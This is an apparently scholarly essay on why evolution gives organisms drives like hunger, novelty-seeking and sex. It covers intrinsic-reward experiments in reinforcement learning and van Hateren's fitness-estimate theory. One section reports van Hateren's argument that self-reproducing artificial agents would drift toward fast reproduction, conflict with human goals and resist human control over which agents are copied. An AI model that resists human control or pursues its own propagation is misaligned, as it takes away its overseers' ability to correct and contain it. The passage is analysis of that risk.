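The case for rewarding food in this model depends on organisms having few offspring from each source of food. An organism that had thousands from each source, and could tell which offspring came from which, could learn with offspring as the reward instead. A cod lays millions of eggs but can't learn this way, because it doesn't stay to see what becomes of them.

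Robson compares the organism to the chess computer Deep Blue. The program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches some moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by which pieces remain and where they are. Those scores could come from analysis of many finished games, much as the value of a food comes from many finished lives. A program that could search every line to the end would need only the final results, not scores for the positions along the way.

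Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain the same arrangement as a division of knowledge. An inherited desire for food reflects a long evolutionary history in which food improved fitness, but only the individual can find out where food is today. A creature that inherits the desire and uses its own information to find food benefits from both sources of knowledge.

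### Tastes as corrections to mistaken beliefs

Robson's animal learns from experience. Samuelson and Swinkels consider an organism that already has beliefs about what its acts will lead to, and ask when selection would still give it a liking for the acts themselves. In their model it meets one opportunity, which one can think of as a chance to eat. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it does not, with probability *q*. It sees an imperfect cue to each probability and forms two estimates. It values reproducing at 1, and it may also get a utility *y* from the act of eating, whatever happens afterwards. Let Δ stand for the true difference *p* − *q*, and δ for the organism's estimate of that difference. It eats when:

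*y* + δ > 0

If *y* is zero, the organism eats only as a means to reproducing. To find the *y* that selection favours, consider the situations in which the organism is just undecided. If eating is in fact the better choice in those situations on average, a slightly stronger taste would tip it the right way, and variants with a stronger taste would spread. If eating is the worse choice, variants with a weaker taste would spread. The process stops when eating is neither better nor worse on average in the undecided cases:

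E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The best *y* is therefore zero only if the organism is right on average when it judges the two options to be equally good. An organism that interprets its cues correctly meets this condition, so selection would attach utility to reproduction alone. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that an organism that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do strictly better with the goal of maximizing its expected number of descendants than with any liking for food or sex.

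In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the organism perceives it exactly. The true value of *q* is always one third, but the organism relies on a worthless cue that is equally likely to suggest anything from 0 to 1. Since the cue suggests one half on average, the organism is too willing to go without food. The best taste turns out to be *y* = 1/3. The probabilities of surviving to reproduce are:

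| | No taste for eating | Taste of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Organism that relies on the worthless cue | 50% | 52.5% |
| Organism that knows the true probabilities | 55.6% | 50% |

The taste recovers nearly half of what the first organism loses through its mistaken belief. The same taste harms the second organism by making it eat at every opportunity, even when the food will almost certainly kill it.

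Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder for selection to improve an organism's beliefs than to add a taste. A description of basic grammar, some of which people seem to be born with, fits into a couple of dozen pages, but even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. In their model, the organism has to interpret every cue by the same rule, and no single rule is right in all situations. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but the argument still holds if inherited ways of interpreting evidence are coarse compared with the variety of situations an organism meets, which is hard to doubt.

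On this account, the strength of a drive depends on what the organism fails to understand about an act, not on how much the act contributes to fitness. Somebody who wants sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate urge to court. By contrast, people can put off blinking for only a few seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because people are unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that not blinking is a good idea.

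A drive can also depend on what is in front of the organism. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine an ancestor who could judge fairly well whether a hunting trip was dangerous, but not whether it was safe to skip a meal, since a famine might follow many good years. If he enjoyed steak enough to eat it whenever he could, he would also go hunting when it was too dangerous. Selection could do better by making it unpleasant to see a steak and not eat it. He would then follow his own judgement about hunting but find it hard to leave meat in front of him. People put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner because this kind of drive makes them hard to resist when they are in sight. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that the resulting inner conflict can improve fitness, and need not come from a mismatch between ancient drives and modern surroundings.

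However, the organism in the model still wants to reproduce. It always gets a utility of 1 from reproducing, and its taste for eating is added to that. The model therefore explains why a creature would want food and sex as well as descendants, but not why it would want them instead of descendants. Most animals presumably lack a desire for descendants because they cannot represent descendants at all, or cannot connect them with what they are doing now. The model implies that if a species could do both, selection would favour some desire for descendants alongside the older drives.

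### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists have posed the same question about learning programs. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. The programmer normally rewards the result she wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. Their fitness function *F* assigns a score to the agent's whole history *h*, in the way that an animal's life might be scored by its reproductive success. The agent never learns from *F*. It learns from an internal reward function *r*, which says how rewarding each state is. The best reward function is the one whose agent has the highest expected fitness across the environments it might be born into:

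*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

During its lifetime, the agent searches for behaviour that brings reward. An outer search, which stands in for evolution, compares the fitness that each available reward function leads to and selects the function with the highest.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird on a grid of nine squares. The three rows are corridors, each with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at one of the dead ends, and the bird cannot see it from any other square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at one of the other two dead ends. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

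The bird learns from experience how its world works and plans accordingly, but it plans as if only what it currently perceives mattered, so it cannot consider which corridors it has already checked. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards with two components, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place. They averaged the scores over 200 sampled environments.

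| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about fitness did far worse than one that cared about nothing. Its faulty model predicted food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best bird had the same faulty model, but its liking for novelty kept it moving from corridor to corridor. It also needed some reward for eating, because otherwise it would have walked past the worms.

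The best reward had to score at least as high as the reward for eating only, because the search included both. The experiment shows how large the difference is, but that size depends on the tiny world and on a novelty component that the researchers chose because they expected it to help. Eating also counts as fitness here by definition. For a real bird, eating is one of the intermediate goods, and fitness depends on births, which happen much less often than meals.

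An earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues produced something like thirst. Their agent gained fitness only by eating, but it could not eat while it was thirsty, and food and water were in different corners of a larger grid. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward made being thirsty worse than not being thirsty. The penalty had to be about the right size, because some agents found relief from thirst so rewarding that they drank when they should have been eating.

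In one version of another experiment, closed boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes. Agents with this reward spent the first half opening empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes. Singh and colleagues compare this behaviour to play, which may be rewarding to young animals for a similar reason.

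Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied how limited the agent was by controlling how many steps ahead it could plan. They used the same bird and corridors, but let the bird see the worm from anywhere. Reaching the worm and eating it never required planning more than eight steps ahead. A bird that plans three steps ahead, is rewarded only for eating and stands six steps from the worm has no reason to prefer one move to another, so it wanders at random. If it is also rewarded for novelty, it explores systematically until the worm comes within range. With the best reward, some birds did at least as well as birds that planned two steps further ahead but were rewarded only for eating. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, no other reward could improve on the reward for eating.

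If an agent had no limits and its reward were fitness, it would always find the behaviour with the highest expected fitness, so no other reward could lead to anything better. A different reward can help only if the agent would otherwise fall short, for example because it cannot plan far enough, remember enough or live long enough to learn. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that every practical learning agent has some such limit.

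The right reward only partly makes up for a limitation. Sorg and colleagues also gave the best reward to the bird that could not see distant worms, and over 200,000 steps it ate a worm about every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of which corridors it had searched, and used this to plan, ate one about every 9 steps. The bird rewarded only for eating averaged fewer than two worms in the entire run.

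### Adaptation-executers

Tooby and Cosmides concluded that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that selection cannot "see" an organism in a particular situation and fit its behaviour to it. An animal has the mechanisms that served its ancestors well, and these keep working in the same way after conditions change.

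Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, opened his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* with their sentence. Fifty thousand years ago, he writes, human taste buds led people to sugar and fat, the scarcest and most important foods. In rich countries today, calories are so plentiful that they do harm, and bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts used to provide, but people still have the same taste buds. If taste did track fitness, according to the LessWrong Wiki's article, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Contraception similarly separates sex from reproduction.

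Many animals do more than run through fixed routines, although the word "executer" can suggest otherwise. Rats, for example, can press a lever to get food and not from habit. Deep Blue also executed instructions, yet we can explain its moves by saying that it was trying to win. A chess program that finds a forced checkmate will play it, whatever score it gives to the pieces. People, by contrast, do not stop liking ice cream when they learn that it is bad for them. Their adaptations give them goals, which they may pursue with great ingenuity, but those goals need not give way to fitness when the two conflict.

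These goals don't obviously reduce to one. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes evolution as optimizing a single objective, but the organisms it produces as having several objectives and no primary one. Eating, drinking, sexual contact and the company of others are each rewarding in themselves, while reproduction is not directly rewarding and results from pursuing the other goals. Even the need for a single nutrient can involve several signals. When an animal eats salt, receptors in the mouth, signals from digestion and detectors of the blood's concentration all affect how much more salt it wants.

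Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single reward signal could combine such objectives, partly because the objectives work on different timescales. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately, but it can tolerate hunger for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues were replying to a paper in which David Silver, Singh and others argued that maximizing one numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence.

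A weighted sum of objectives can rule out a compromise that an animal needs. Suppose an animal can have 10 units of food and no safety, 10 units of safety and no food, or 4 units of each. Whatever fixed positive weights it gives food and safety, one of the extremes always scores higher than the compromise, even though the compromise may be the only option that keeps it alive. If the animal multiplied the two amounts instead, it would still get a single number for each option, but the compromise would score 16 and the extremes zero. Differences in timescale don't rule out a single number either, since a reward can depend on the animal's present state, as it did for the simulated agent that had to drink before it could eat. Whether brains combine their objectives into one number is therefore still an open question. If they do, the arguments from limited information give no reason to expect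 that number to be fitness.

The list of goals may not even be fixed. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, doubts that a single ultimate objective such as reproductive fitness can account for all intelligence, and thinks that the ability to invent new objectives may be an important part of human intelligence. He suggests that people are drawn to goals that seem likely to turn out better than they currently expect, and lose interest once they reach them. As one example, he cites an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz with four- and five-year-olds. Some pencils on the wall were within easy reach, and others were so high that the children had to jump. Most children took an easy one when the experimenters asked for a pencil, but children invited to play were more willing to jump for the high ones.

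## An organism's internal estimate of its own fitness

J. H. van Hateren, of the University of Groningen, thinks that every living thing continually estimates its own fitness and changes itself more when the estimate is low. The estimate is a very simple self-model, since it sums up the organism's own prospects, and even a bacterium could have one. An animal with hunger, fear and lust can do well without such an overall measure.

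In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents* (2015), van Hateren defines an organism's actual fitness, f_true, as the number of offspring it can expect per unit of time, and calls the organism's internal estimate of that fitness f_est. f_true depends on far more than any organism could model, whereas f_est depends only on what the organism can sense. *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* (van Hateren, 2015) gives the example of a bacterium that lowers its estimate when it senses a lack of nutrients or signs of an attack by amoebae. Van Hateren supposes that f_est exists only implicitly, in the combined working of many processes across the body, so no single molecule or nerve cell has to carry its value.

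### The two loops

Van Hateren's reproductive loop is ordinary natural selection, in which organisms reproduce at the rate f_true. It would work even if no organism estimated anything.

The other loop runs through f_est. The lower the estimate, the more the organism's structure and behaviour vary at random. Each change alters f_true, the estimate roughly follows, and the new estimate sets the size of the next change. Some of the variation is hereditary, as when a cell under stress mutates more, and its effects appear over generations. The rest is in behaviour and takes effect within one lifetime. Van Hateren counts changes inside a single cell as behaviour.

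The estimate controls the size of the changes, not their direction. A hungry animal that knows where to find food goes there. The second loop handles problems that neither learning nor past selection has solved.

Most random changes to a working organism do harm, but an organism in serious trouble has little to lose. The simulations in *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (van Hateren, 2013) make it possible to put numbers on this. An organism's heredity is a single number *h*, and the best value of *h* at any time is *E*, which changes unpredictably. An organism's expected number of offspring per lifetime is:

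f_true = 3 × exp(−(*h* − *E*)²/50) × exp(−*N*/10,000)

*N* is the total number of organisms, so the last factor represents crowding. The *h* of each offspring differs from its parent's by a random amount with standard deviation λ, which depends on the parent's estimate:

λ = 3.6/(f_est + 0.1)

Suppose an organism is 10 units from the best value, there is no crowding, and its estimate is correct. It can expect only 0.4 offspring, so its line will probably die out. Its λ is 7.1. About half of any offspring will be further from the best value, but 22% will land within 5 units of it, where they can expect at least 1.8 offspring each. These few can then multiply, which on average makes up for the many failures. With a λ of 2, which van Hateren found to be close to the best fixed λ, only 0.6% would get that near. An organism already at the best value should not have so large a λ, because a λ of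 7.1 would put 48% of its offspring more than 5 units away.

### Populations in competition

Van Hateren ran 100 contests in which a population that adjusted λ in this way competed for limited resources with one that kept it fixed at a value from 0.5 to 3.5. The adjusting population won every time, and the fixed one dwindled over several hundred lifetimes. Adjustable variation also won when organisms could change their behaviour during life, and when they could try out behaviours in a neural simulation before acting.

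These contests show that the mechanism can evolve under favourable conditions, where organisms know their fitness exactly and making the estimate does not reduce it. Van Hateren introduced only small errors, such as a 10% error in the maximum fitness or an error of one unit in the distance from *E*, and got similar results. He did not test an estimate that left out a relevant factor or included an irrelevant one. He also did not test a simpler rival, such as an organism that varies more when food is short and ignores everything else. Because there was only one environmental variable, an organism that responded to that variable alone would probably do almost as well as one that estimated its fitness.

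A real organism also has many traits. Suppose the organism in trouble has ten, nine at their best values and one 10 units off. If it raises λ to 7.1 for all ten, about 0.06% of its offspring will have every trait within 5 units of its best value, compared with about 0.55% if it leaves λ at 2. More variation helps only if most of it affects the trait that is causing the trouble. Van Hateren accepts that organisms would have to vary some things more than others, and expects the right weights to evolve, but a model with one trait cannot test this.

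A later set of simulations concerns what f_true should include. In *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (van Hateren, 2015), organisms gain fitness by helping one another, and gain more in larger groups. In one population, organisms help those with the same heredity. In the other, they help those with the same phenotype, whatever their heredity. The second population won all 100 contests. Behaviour adapts faster than heredity, so more organisms share a successful phenotype than share a successful *h*, and their groups are larger. Van Hateren concludes that fitness, particularly in humans, includes making others similar to oneself and helping those who already are. A teacher with many followers and no children could then have high fitness. But the simulation result depends on helpers receiving as much help as they give, and the model leaves out freeloaders.

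### Three kinds of error

Van Hateren also uses the estimate to explain aboutness, the property by which the word "tree" refers to trees. Each organism produces f_est internally, and members of the same species may do so differently. But he argues that a surviving organism's f_est is about its f_true, because organisms whose estimates had nothing to do with their fitness would have lost out to others. The parts of the estimate are about the corresponding parts of fitness. For example, a bacterium's internal measure of glucose is about the glucose around it. In his view, the meaning of words ultimately has the same source.

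Van Hateren distinguishes three ways the estimate can be wrong. The organism may leave out a factor that affects its fitness, estimate or weight a factor badly, or include an irrelevant factor. He compares the last error to thinking about a unicorn, because part of the estimate refers to something that is not a factor in f_true.

An imaginary pond snail can make all three errors. Its fitness depends on the amount of algae, *A*, and on parasites, *P*. The snail cannot detect parasites, gives algae half the weight it should, and reacts to ripples on the water, *W*, which do not affect it at all:

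f_true = 0.2 + 2*A* − 1.5*P*

f_est = 0.9 + *A* − 1.2*W*

In the pond where the snail's ancestors lived, *A* was 0.7 and there were no parasites or ripples, so both formulas give 1.6. The table shows how much the snail's behaviour varies, as a multiple of the usual amount, when one thing changes at a time. As in the simulations, variation is proportional to 1/(f_est + 0.1).

| Change in the pond | f_true | f_est | Variation in behaviour | Variation if the estimate were correct |
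|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Parasites spread (*P* = 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Algae become scarce (*A* = 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Wind ripples the water (*W* = 1) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1 |

When parasites spread, the snail keeps grazing in the same places while its line dies out. When algae become scarce, it reacts in the right way but too weakly, because its estimate stays above 1, the level at which a line replaces itself. When the wind rises, it abandons habits that worked well, and its true fitness will probably fall. It keeps changing its behavior until it happens to reach still water, then settles down, whether or not it finds food there.

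None of these errors mattered in the old pond, so selection did not act against them. An error can become useful, as van Hateren points out. If wind later brings parasites into the pond, the snails that react to ripples will be the first to leave. He expects a lasting mismatch to disappear through learning or selection, but selection takes generations, and a snail may live its whole life by a bad estimate. In social species, communication can help, because animals that signal danger to each other have a reason to agree on what counts as dangerous. The snail makes its errors without reasoning, unlike an organism that draws a false conclusion about its purpose.

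### Functions as things the estimate monitors

Van Hateren bases a definition of function on the same process. A trait has a function for an organism if the organism's estimator monitors how well the trait works. Like the selected-effects account, this definition allows for malfunction. A malformed heart still has a function because the estimator still takes account of the circulation. A polar bear's fur still has the function of keeping in heat in a tropical zoo, although it lowers the bear's fitness there.

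Van Hateren's account and the selected-effects account disagree about an exact copy of an animal, formed by chance. On the selected-effects account, the copy's heart has no function because the copy has no history of selection. On van Hateren's account, it has the same function as the original's because the copy has the same estimator. But if real animals have no estimator, their hearts have no function in his sense, however much they contribute to fitness.

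### Whether organisms make such an estimate

Van Hateren has no direct evidence for the estimator and calls it a theoretical conjecture. He thinks researchers would be very unlikely to come across it by chance, because it only changes the amount of random variation in an organism full of more regular processes.

Van Hateren's indirect evidence comes from organisms that vary more when conditions are poor. Cells mutate more when they lack nutrients or encounter toxins. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in runs interrupted by random tumbles, and the pattern depends on the nutrients available. The nematode worm *C. elegans* adjusts its turning in a similar way, and many animals search a wider area when a patch yields little food. In brains, dopamine helps adjust connections when rewards differ from what the animal predicted. In *A theory of consciousness* (2019), he adds that large parts of the brain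 evaluate what is good or bad for the organism, but he then builds on the assumption that the estimator exists.

A separate gauge for each problem could explain all of this. The bacterium needs to track only nutrients, not its fitness. A starving cell might mutate more because it can no longer copy or repair its DNA accurately, so the extra mutations would be a symptom of stress rather than a response to it. Van Hateren concedes that his examples may have other explanations. Stress-induced variation therefore supports the claim that organisms vary more in bad conditions, but not the claim that they combine those conditions into an estimate of fitness.

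Another of his examples suggests how to distinguish a single overall estimate from separate gauges. If a chemical interferes with an animal's haemoglobin, ordinary control mechanisms will adjust its breathing. Van Hateren predicts that the shortage of oxygen will also lower f_est and increase variation elsewhere, until the animal perhaps happens upon a less energetic way of life. An experimenter could therefore cause one kind of problem and look for more variation in unrelated behaviour, then improve something else, such as the food supply, and see whether the variation falls again. If the animal had only separate gauges, there would be no reason to expect either effect. Van Hateren thinks that quantitative tests are probably feasible only in very simple organisms.

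### Whether a high estimate is a goal

Van Hateren argues that high f_est is a real goal, whereas high f_true is not, because natural selection has no foresight. He illustrates this with a simulation in which variation depends on something unrelated to fitness. One in every four values of *h* had a λ of 0.5 and the others had 3.5. After ten lifetimes, organisms had accumulated at the values with low λ, although these were no better for reproduction. He infers that whatever reduces variation acts as a goal. Selection would eliminate an arbitrary goal like this one, so only an estimate of fitness can serve as a goal in the long run.

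But sand on a vibrating metal plate also collects where the plate moves least, and nobody thinks the sand has a goal. Van Hateren could answer that the sand has no internal state that stands for anything, while selection keeps f_est close to f_true. That difference is real, but it concerns what f_est represents and does not show that the organism is trying to raise f_est. Okasha's best candidate for what goal-directed processes share was an inner representation of the endpoint, but a bacterium's f_est represents only how well the bacterium is doing now. An animal that estimates the fitness of several possible actions before choosing one comes much closer to having a goal in Okasha's sense.

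Even that animal's goal would be a high estimate rather than reproduction. Van Hateren says an organism's more specific goals always serve f_est but may not serve f_true. The snail that settles in still water has raised its f_est but may not have more offspring as a result.

### An artificial agent with both loops

Van Hateren also asks whether engineers could build such an agent, so that its symbols would mean something to the agent itself and not only to its users. They would have to give it the means to gather materials and reproduce on its own, a structure that could keep evolving, and an initial f_est. He concludes that there would be compelling reasons not to build one. The agents would sometimes multiply like a plague and would compete with living things, including humans. Their overall goal would be fast reproduction, which is independent of human goals and would probably conflict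 with them.

Engineers might try to give the agents a different goal, such as speed. Robots could estimate how fast they move, and vary less when they are fast. But if the robots also copy themselves, selection will favour the ones that make the most copies, and any change to the estimate that helps them do so will spread. Van Hateren expects such a substitute to turn into an estimate of fitness "gradually, but inevitably", and sooner in intelligent agents, because intelligence requires being able to keep changing one's more specific goals.

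This drift happens only if the robots reproduce by themselves and their estimate can change. Engineers could try to isolate the estimate from evolution and learning, but van Hateren doubts they could keep it isolated. People could also decide which robots to copy, as farmers decide which animals to breed. Van Hateren thinks agents intelligent enough to reason with symbols would resist this control, and that imposing it on them would presumably be unethical.

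## How an intelligent organism could work out that it was selected to reproduce

The snail that gives up good habits whenever the wind rises cannot ask whether ripples matter, but an organism that can reason could study itself and ask what selection shaped it to do. Its evidence would come from its behaviour, the design of its body, and how organisms like it came to exist. Behaviour is a poor guide, although it is the most obvious place to start.

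### Inferring a goal from behaviour

When somebody opens the fridge and takes out the milk, an onlooker concludes that she wanted milk. Computer scientists have tried to automate this kind of inference with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent chooses the best available action, apart from random mistakes. But real agents also make systematic mistakes, for example because they plan too few steps ahead or have false beliefs.

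Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming that the agent is rational. They describe an agent as a pair. The reward function *R* gives the value of each act in each situation, and the planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, with whatever biases and blunders the agent has. An observer who knows the agent's complete behaviour, π, has to find a pair for which:

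*p*(*R*) = π

Their first theorem is that for any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line, because *p* can be a planner that produces π whatever *R* is.

For example, suppose an animal eats whenever it finds food and attacks any predator that approaches its young. At least four explanations fit:

| The animal's goal | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To leave many descendants | It picks the act that serves its goal best |
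| To leave few descendants | It picks the act that serves its goal worst |
| None | It eats and attacks from fixed habit |
| To do exactly what it does | It picks the act with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the animal for longer would not help. Experiments like Dickinson's with rats can settle some questions about goals, but an animal that wants many descendants and always picks the best act for that goal will behave the same in every experiment as one that wants few and always picks the worst.

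Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure, the strange explanations are not complicated enough to dismiss. Reversing both the goal and the way of choosing adds only two minus signs to the program. The explanations in the last two rows need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to contain in some form.

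A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the agent's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. The whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the realistic explanation was a single character.

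People nonetheless infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how competent they are, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. An intelligent organism could make similar assumptions about itself. It could also consult its feelings, although people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions they are asked.

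### Acts that separate rival goals

If the organism assumes that it is competent and well informed, it can learn more from some of its acts than from others. The table shows whether a person who had only the goal at the top of each column, and who understood the consequences, would normally have a reason to perform each act.

| Act | Staying alive | Bodily pleasure | Raising children | Leaving descendants |
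|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a meal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex without contraception | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarding one's child from a dangerous animal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sex with contraception | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adopting an unrelated baby | No | No | Yes | No |
| Donating sperm and never meeting the children | No | No | No | Yes |

Eating is useless as evidence because all four goals require it. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* makes this point about a creature that values only reproduction. Such a creature will eat even without an appetite if it knows that it needs food to reproduce. Similarly, if it knows that aimless exploration tends to be useful, it will explore for the sake of its descendants, even without curiosity.

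The other rows do separate the goals, but only roughly. Someone who wants descendants may use contraception if a longer gap between births helps more of the children survive. No single column has a "yes" in every row, so a person who did all six things would have either several goals or one goal and some mistaken beliefs. For example, a man who wants only descendants may raise an unrelated baby because he thinks it is his. A suitable mistaken belief can turn any "no" in the table into a "yes", which is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

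Even a correct inference from behaviour would reveal what the organism wants, not what selection favoured. A couple who use contraception show that they want sex without a baby. This is no evidence against the view that selection produced sexual desire because it led to babies, since the desire is much older than reliable contraception. Similarly, a liver fluke can make an infected ant hold on to the tip of a grass blade in the evening. If the ant could reason, it might wrongly conclude from this behaviour that holding on to grass was its purpose.

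To learn about selection from its own behaviour, an organism would have to ask what its drives achieved in the environment where they evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar idea, reinterpreting human biases as good choices in an ancestral environment. They object that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection does not matter if the organism is looking for evolution's goal, but the first does, because the organism would need to know a good deal about its ancestors before it could interpret its own behaviour.

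In theory, an exception is an animal whose way of choosing is the best one whatever the payoffs, as in Robson's model. It could work out the expected number of offspring from each outcome by looking at its own choices. But no real animal makes the best choice in all possible surroundings, and none could observe itself in all of them.

### What the parts of the body achieve together

The design of the body is better evidence, because many of its parts are useful only for reproduction. In *The Dating, Mating, Baby-Making Animal*, Stewart-Williams and Shermer (2019) imagine an alien scientist who mistakes human beings for machines built in a factory. From their sex organs, wombs and organs for nursing, the alien guesses that somebody designed them to make more machines of the same kind.

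An intelligent organism could reason about its body much as Dawkins's archaeologist reasoned about the slide rule. Lungs, guts and an immune system keep a body alive, so an investigator who examined only these would probably conclude that the body was for surviving. But a womb doesn't help its owner survive, and pregnancy and milk use energy she could have used for herself. Reproduction explains both the womb and the organs that keep her alive, because an animal has to survive long enough to breed.

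Reasoning from design can lead to discoveries. Dawkins gives the example of Karl von Frisch, the zoologist who later decoded the honeybee dance. Von Frisch noticed that flowers pollinated by bees use resources to make coloured pigments, which would be odd if bees could not see colour. Most experts thought that insects could not, but von Frisch's experiments showed that some can.

The method works less well for an organism that has only its own body to study. An intelligent worker honeybee would find a sting, wax glands, pollen baskets on her legs, and ovaries she hardly ever uses. She might reasonably conclude that her purpose was to build and supply a hive. To see how her work contributes to reproduction, she would have to study the queen and the rest of the colony.

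Anatomy also does not easily reveal which measure of reproduction counts. Suppose a bird that lays five eggs could lay eight, but each chick in the larger brood would have a 30% chance of surviving instead of 60%. An investigator who thought the bird was for laying eggs would call it badly designed. Examining its ovary would not reveal the mistake, but counting surviving chicks could, because five eggs produce 3 survivors on average and eight would produce only 2.4.

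An organism can also understand its design correctly while being mistaken about its designer. Ayala (1970) recounts in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that William Paley drew attention to the functional design of the human eye early in the nineteenth century. Paley was right that eyes are for seeing, but he concluded that God had made them. Somebody who believes in a maker can know what wombs are for and still suppose that reproduction serves some further purpose of the maker's. The alien has the same trouble because it cannot imagine why anyone would build machines for such a pointless task.

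### Learning where organisms come from

Natural selection solves the alien's problem because it involves no designer, so an organism that understood it would no longer need to guess at anyone's motives.

An intelligent organism could work out part of this without any theory. All its ancestors had offspring, or it would not exist. But they all breathed too, so a feature they shared is not necessarily what selection favoured. The organism has to compare its ancestors with contemporaries whose lines died out. Those contemporaries also breathed, but they or their offspring reproduced less. The number of offspring matters too, because a variant that usually led to ten would have spread much faster than one that usually led to one, even though an organism can descend from parents of either kind.

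Someone who reasons from origins can easily reach a slightly different answer. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay about the goals of AI systems, Freestone argues that if anything in nature deserves to be called a purpose, it is self-perpetuation, because whatever fails to perpetuate itself disappears. He uses "self-perpetuation" sometimes to mean that an organism stays alive and sometimes to mean that its genes get copied. He also claims that an organism that does not put survival first will die before it can achieve anything else. But a male *Antechinus* that puts mating first and dies within weeks may still leave many young.

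Scientific American's *Is the Meaning of Your Life to Make Babies?* comes closer. It answers yes at the level of genes, as long as protecting relatives counts as well as making babies. But it suggests that having no children may be the best way to preserve the human genome, because overpopulation endangers the species. This argument switches from a gene's success against rival genes to the good of the species.

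### Who knows that sex leads to birth?

This reasoning is much harder for an organism that doesn't know how it reproduces. A bacterium with a mind would almost certainly notice that it divides. The link between mating and birth is harder for a mammal to notice, because weeks or months separate them, and in humans most sexual encounters don't lead to a birth.

The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth argues in Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from* that other animals probably do not know that sex leads to babies. She found no research on the question, so her case is indirect. A male gorilla who takes over a group often kills the infants of the male he defeated. He need not know what a father is or be planning to replace them with his own. If males with this tendency leave more offspring, their sons may inherit it. He may spare his own infants later because they are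 familiar, or because living with them and their mothers changes his hormones.

Dunsworth doubts that apes could work out the connection. In experiments by the primatologist Daniel Povinelli, some chimpanzees learned to sort objects by how hard they were to lift. When they had to sort the objects without lifting them first, they did no better than chance. Dunsworth takes this as a sign that chimpanzees do not think about weight as an unseen cause, and conception is also an unseen cause. Apes save tools and stones for later use, but only for hours or a few days, far less time than a pregnancy lasts. They also have no language in which an ape that made the discovery could tell the others.

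Dunsworth expects that apes would act differently if they did know. Those that wanted offspring might collect semen and insert it by hand. Females that did not want to get pregnant might hide while they were fertile, and parents might take an interest in whom their grown offspring mated with. Apes do none of these things, but neither would an ape that knew where babies come from and had no wish to have them or avoid them. The failures of Povinelli's chimpanzees are better evidence that apes don't know, because they do not depend on what apes want.

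People do work out that sex causes pregnancy, although anthropologists have argued about whether there are exceptions. Early in the twentieth century, Bronisław Malinowski reported that the people of the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea, attributed pregnancy to the spirits of the dead and denied that fathers had any physical part in it. Edmund Leach replied in 1966 that such statements express religious doctrine rather than ignorance.

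More often, people know that sex leads to babies but disagree with modern biology about how. Many peoples in lowland South America believe that more than one man can help form a fetus, a belief anthropologists call partible paternity. Walker, Flinn and Hill (2010), in *Evolutionary history of partible paternity in lowland South America*, compared 128 societies there and found that this belief may be up to twice as common as belief in a single father. It is nearly universal in four large language families, and Walker and colleagues infer from how these languages are related that the belief goes far back in Amazonian prehistory.

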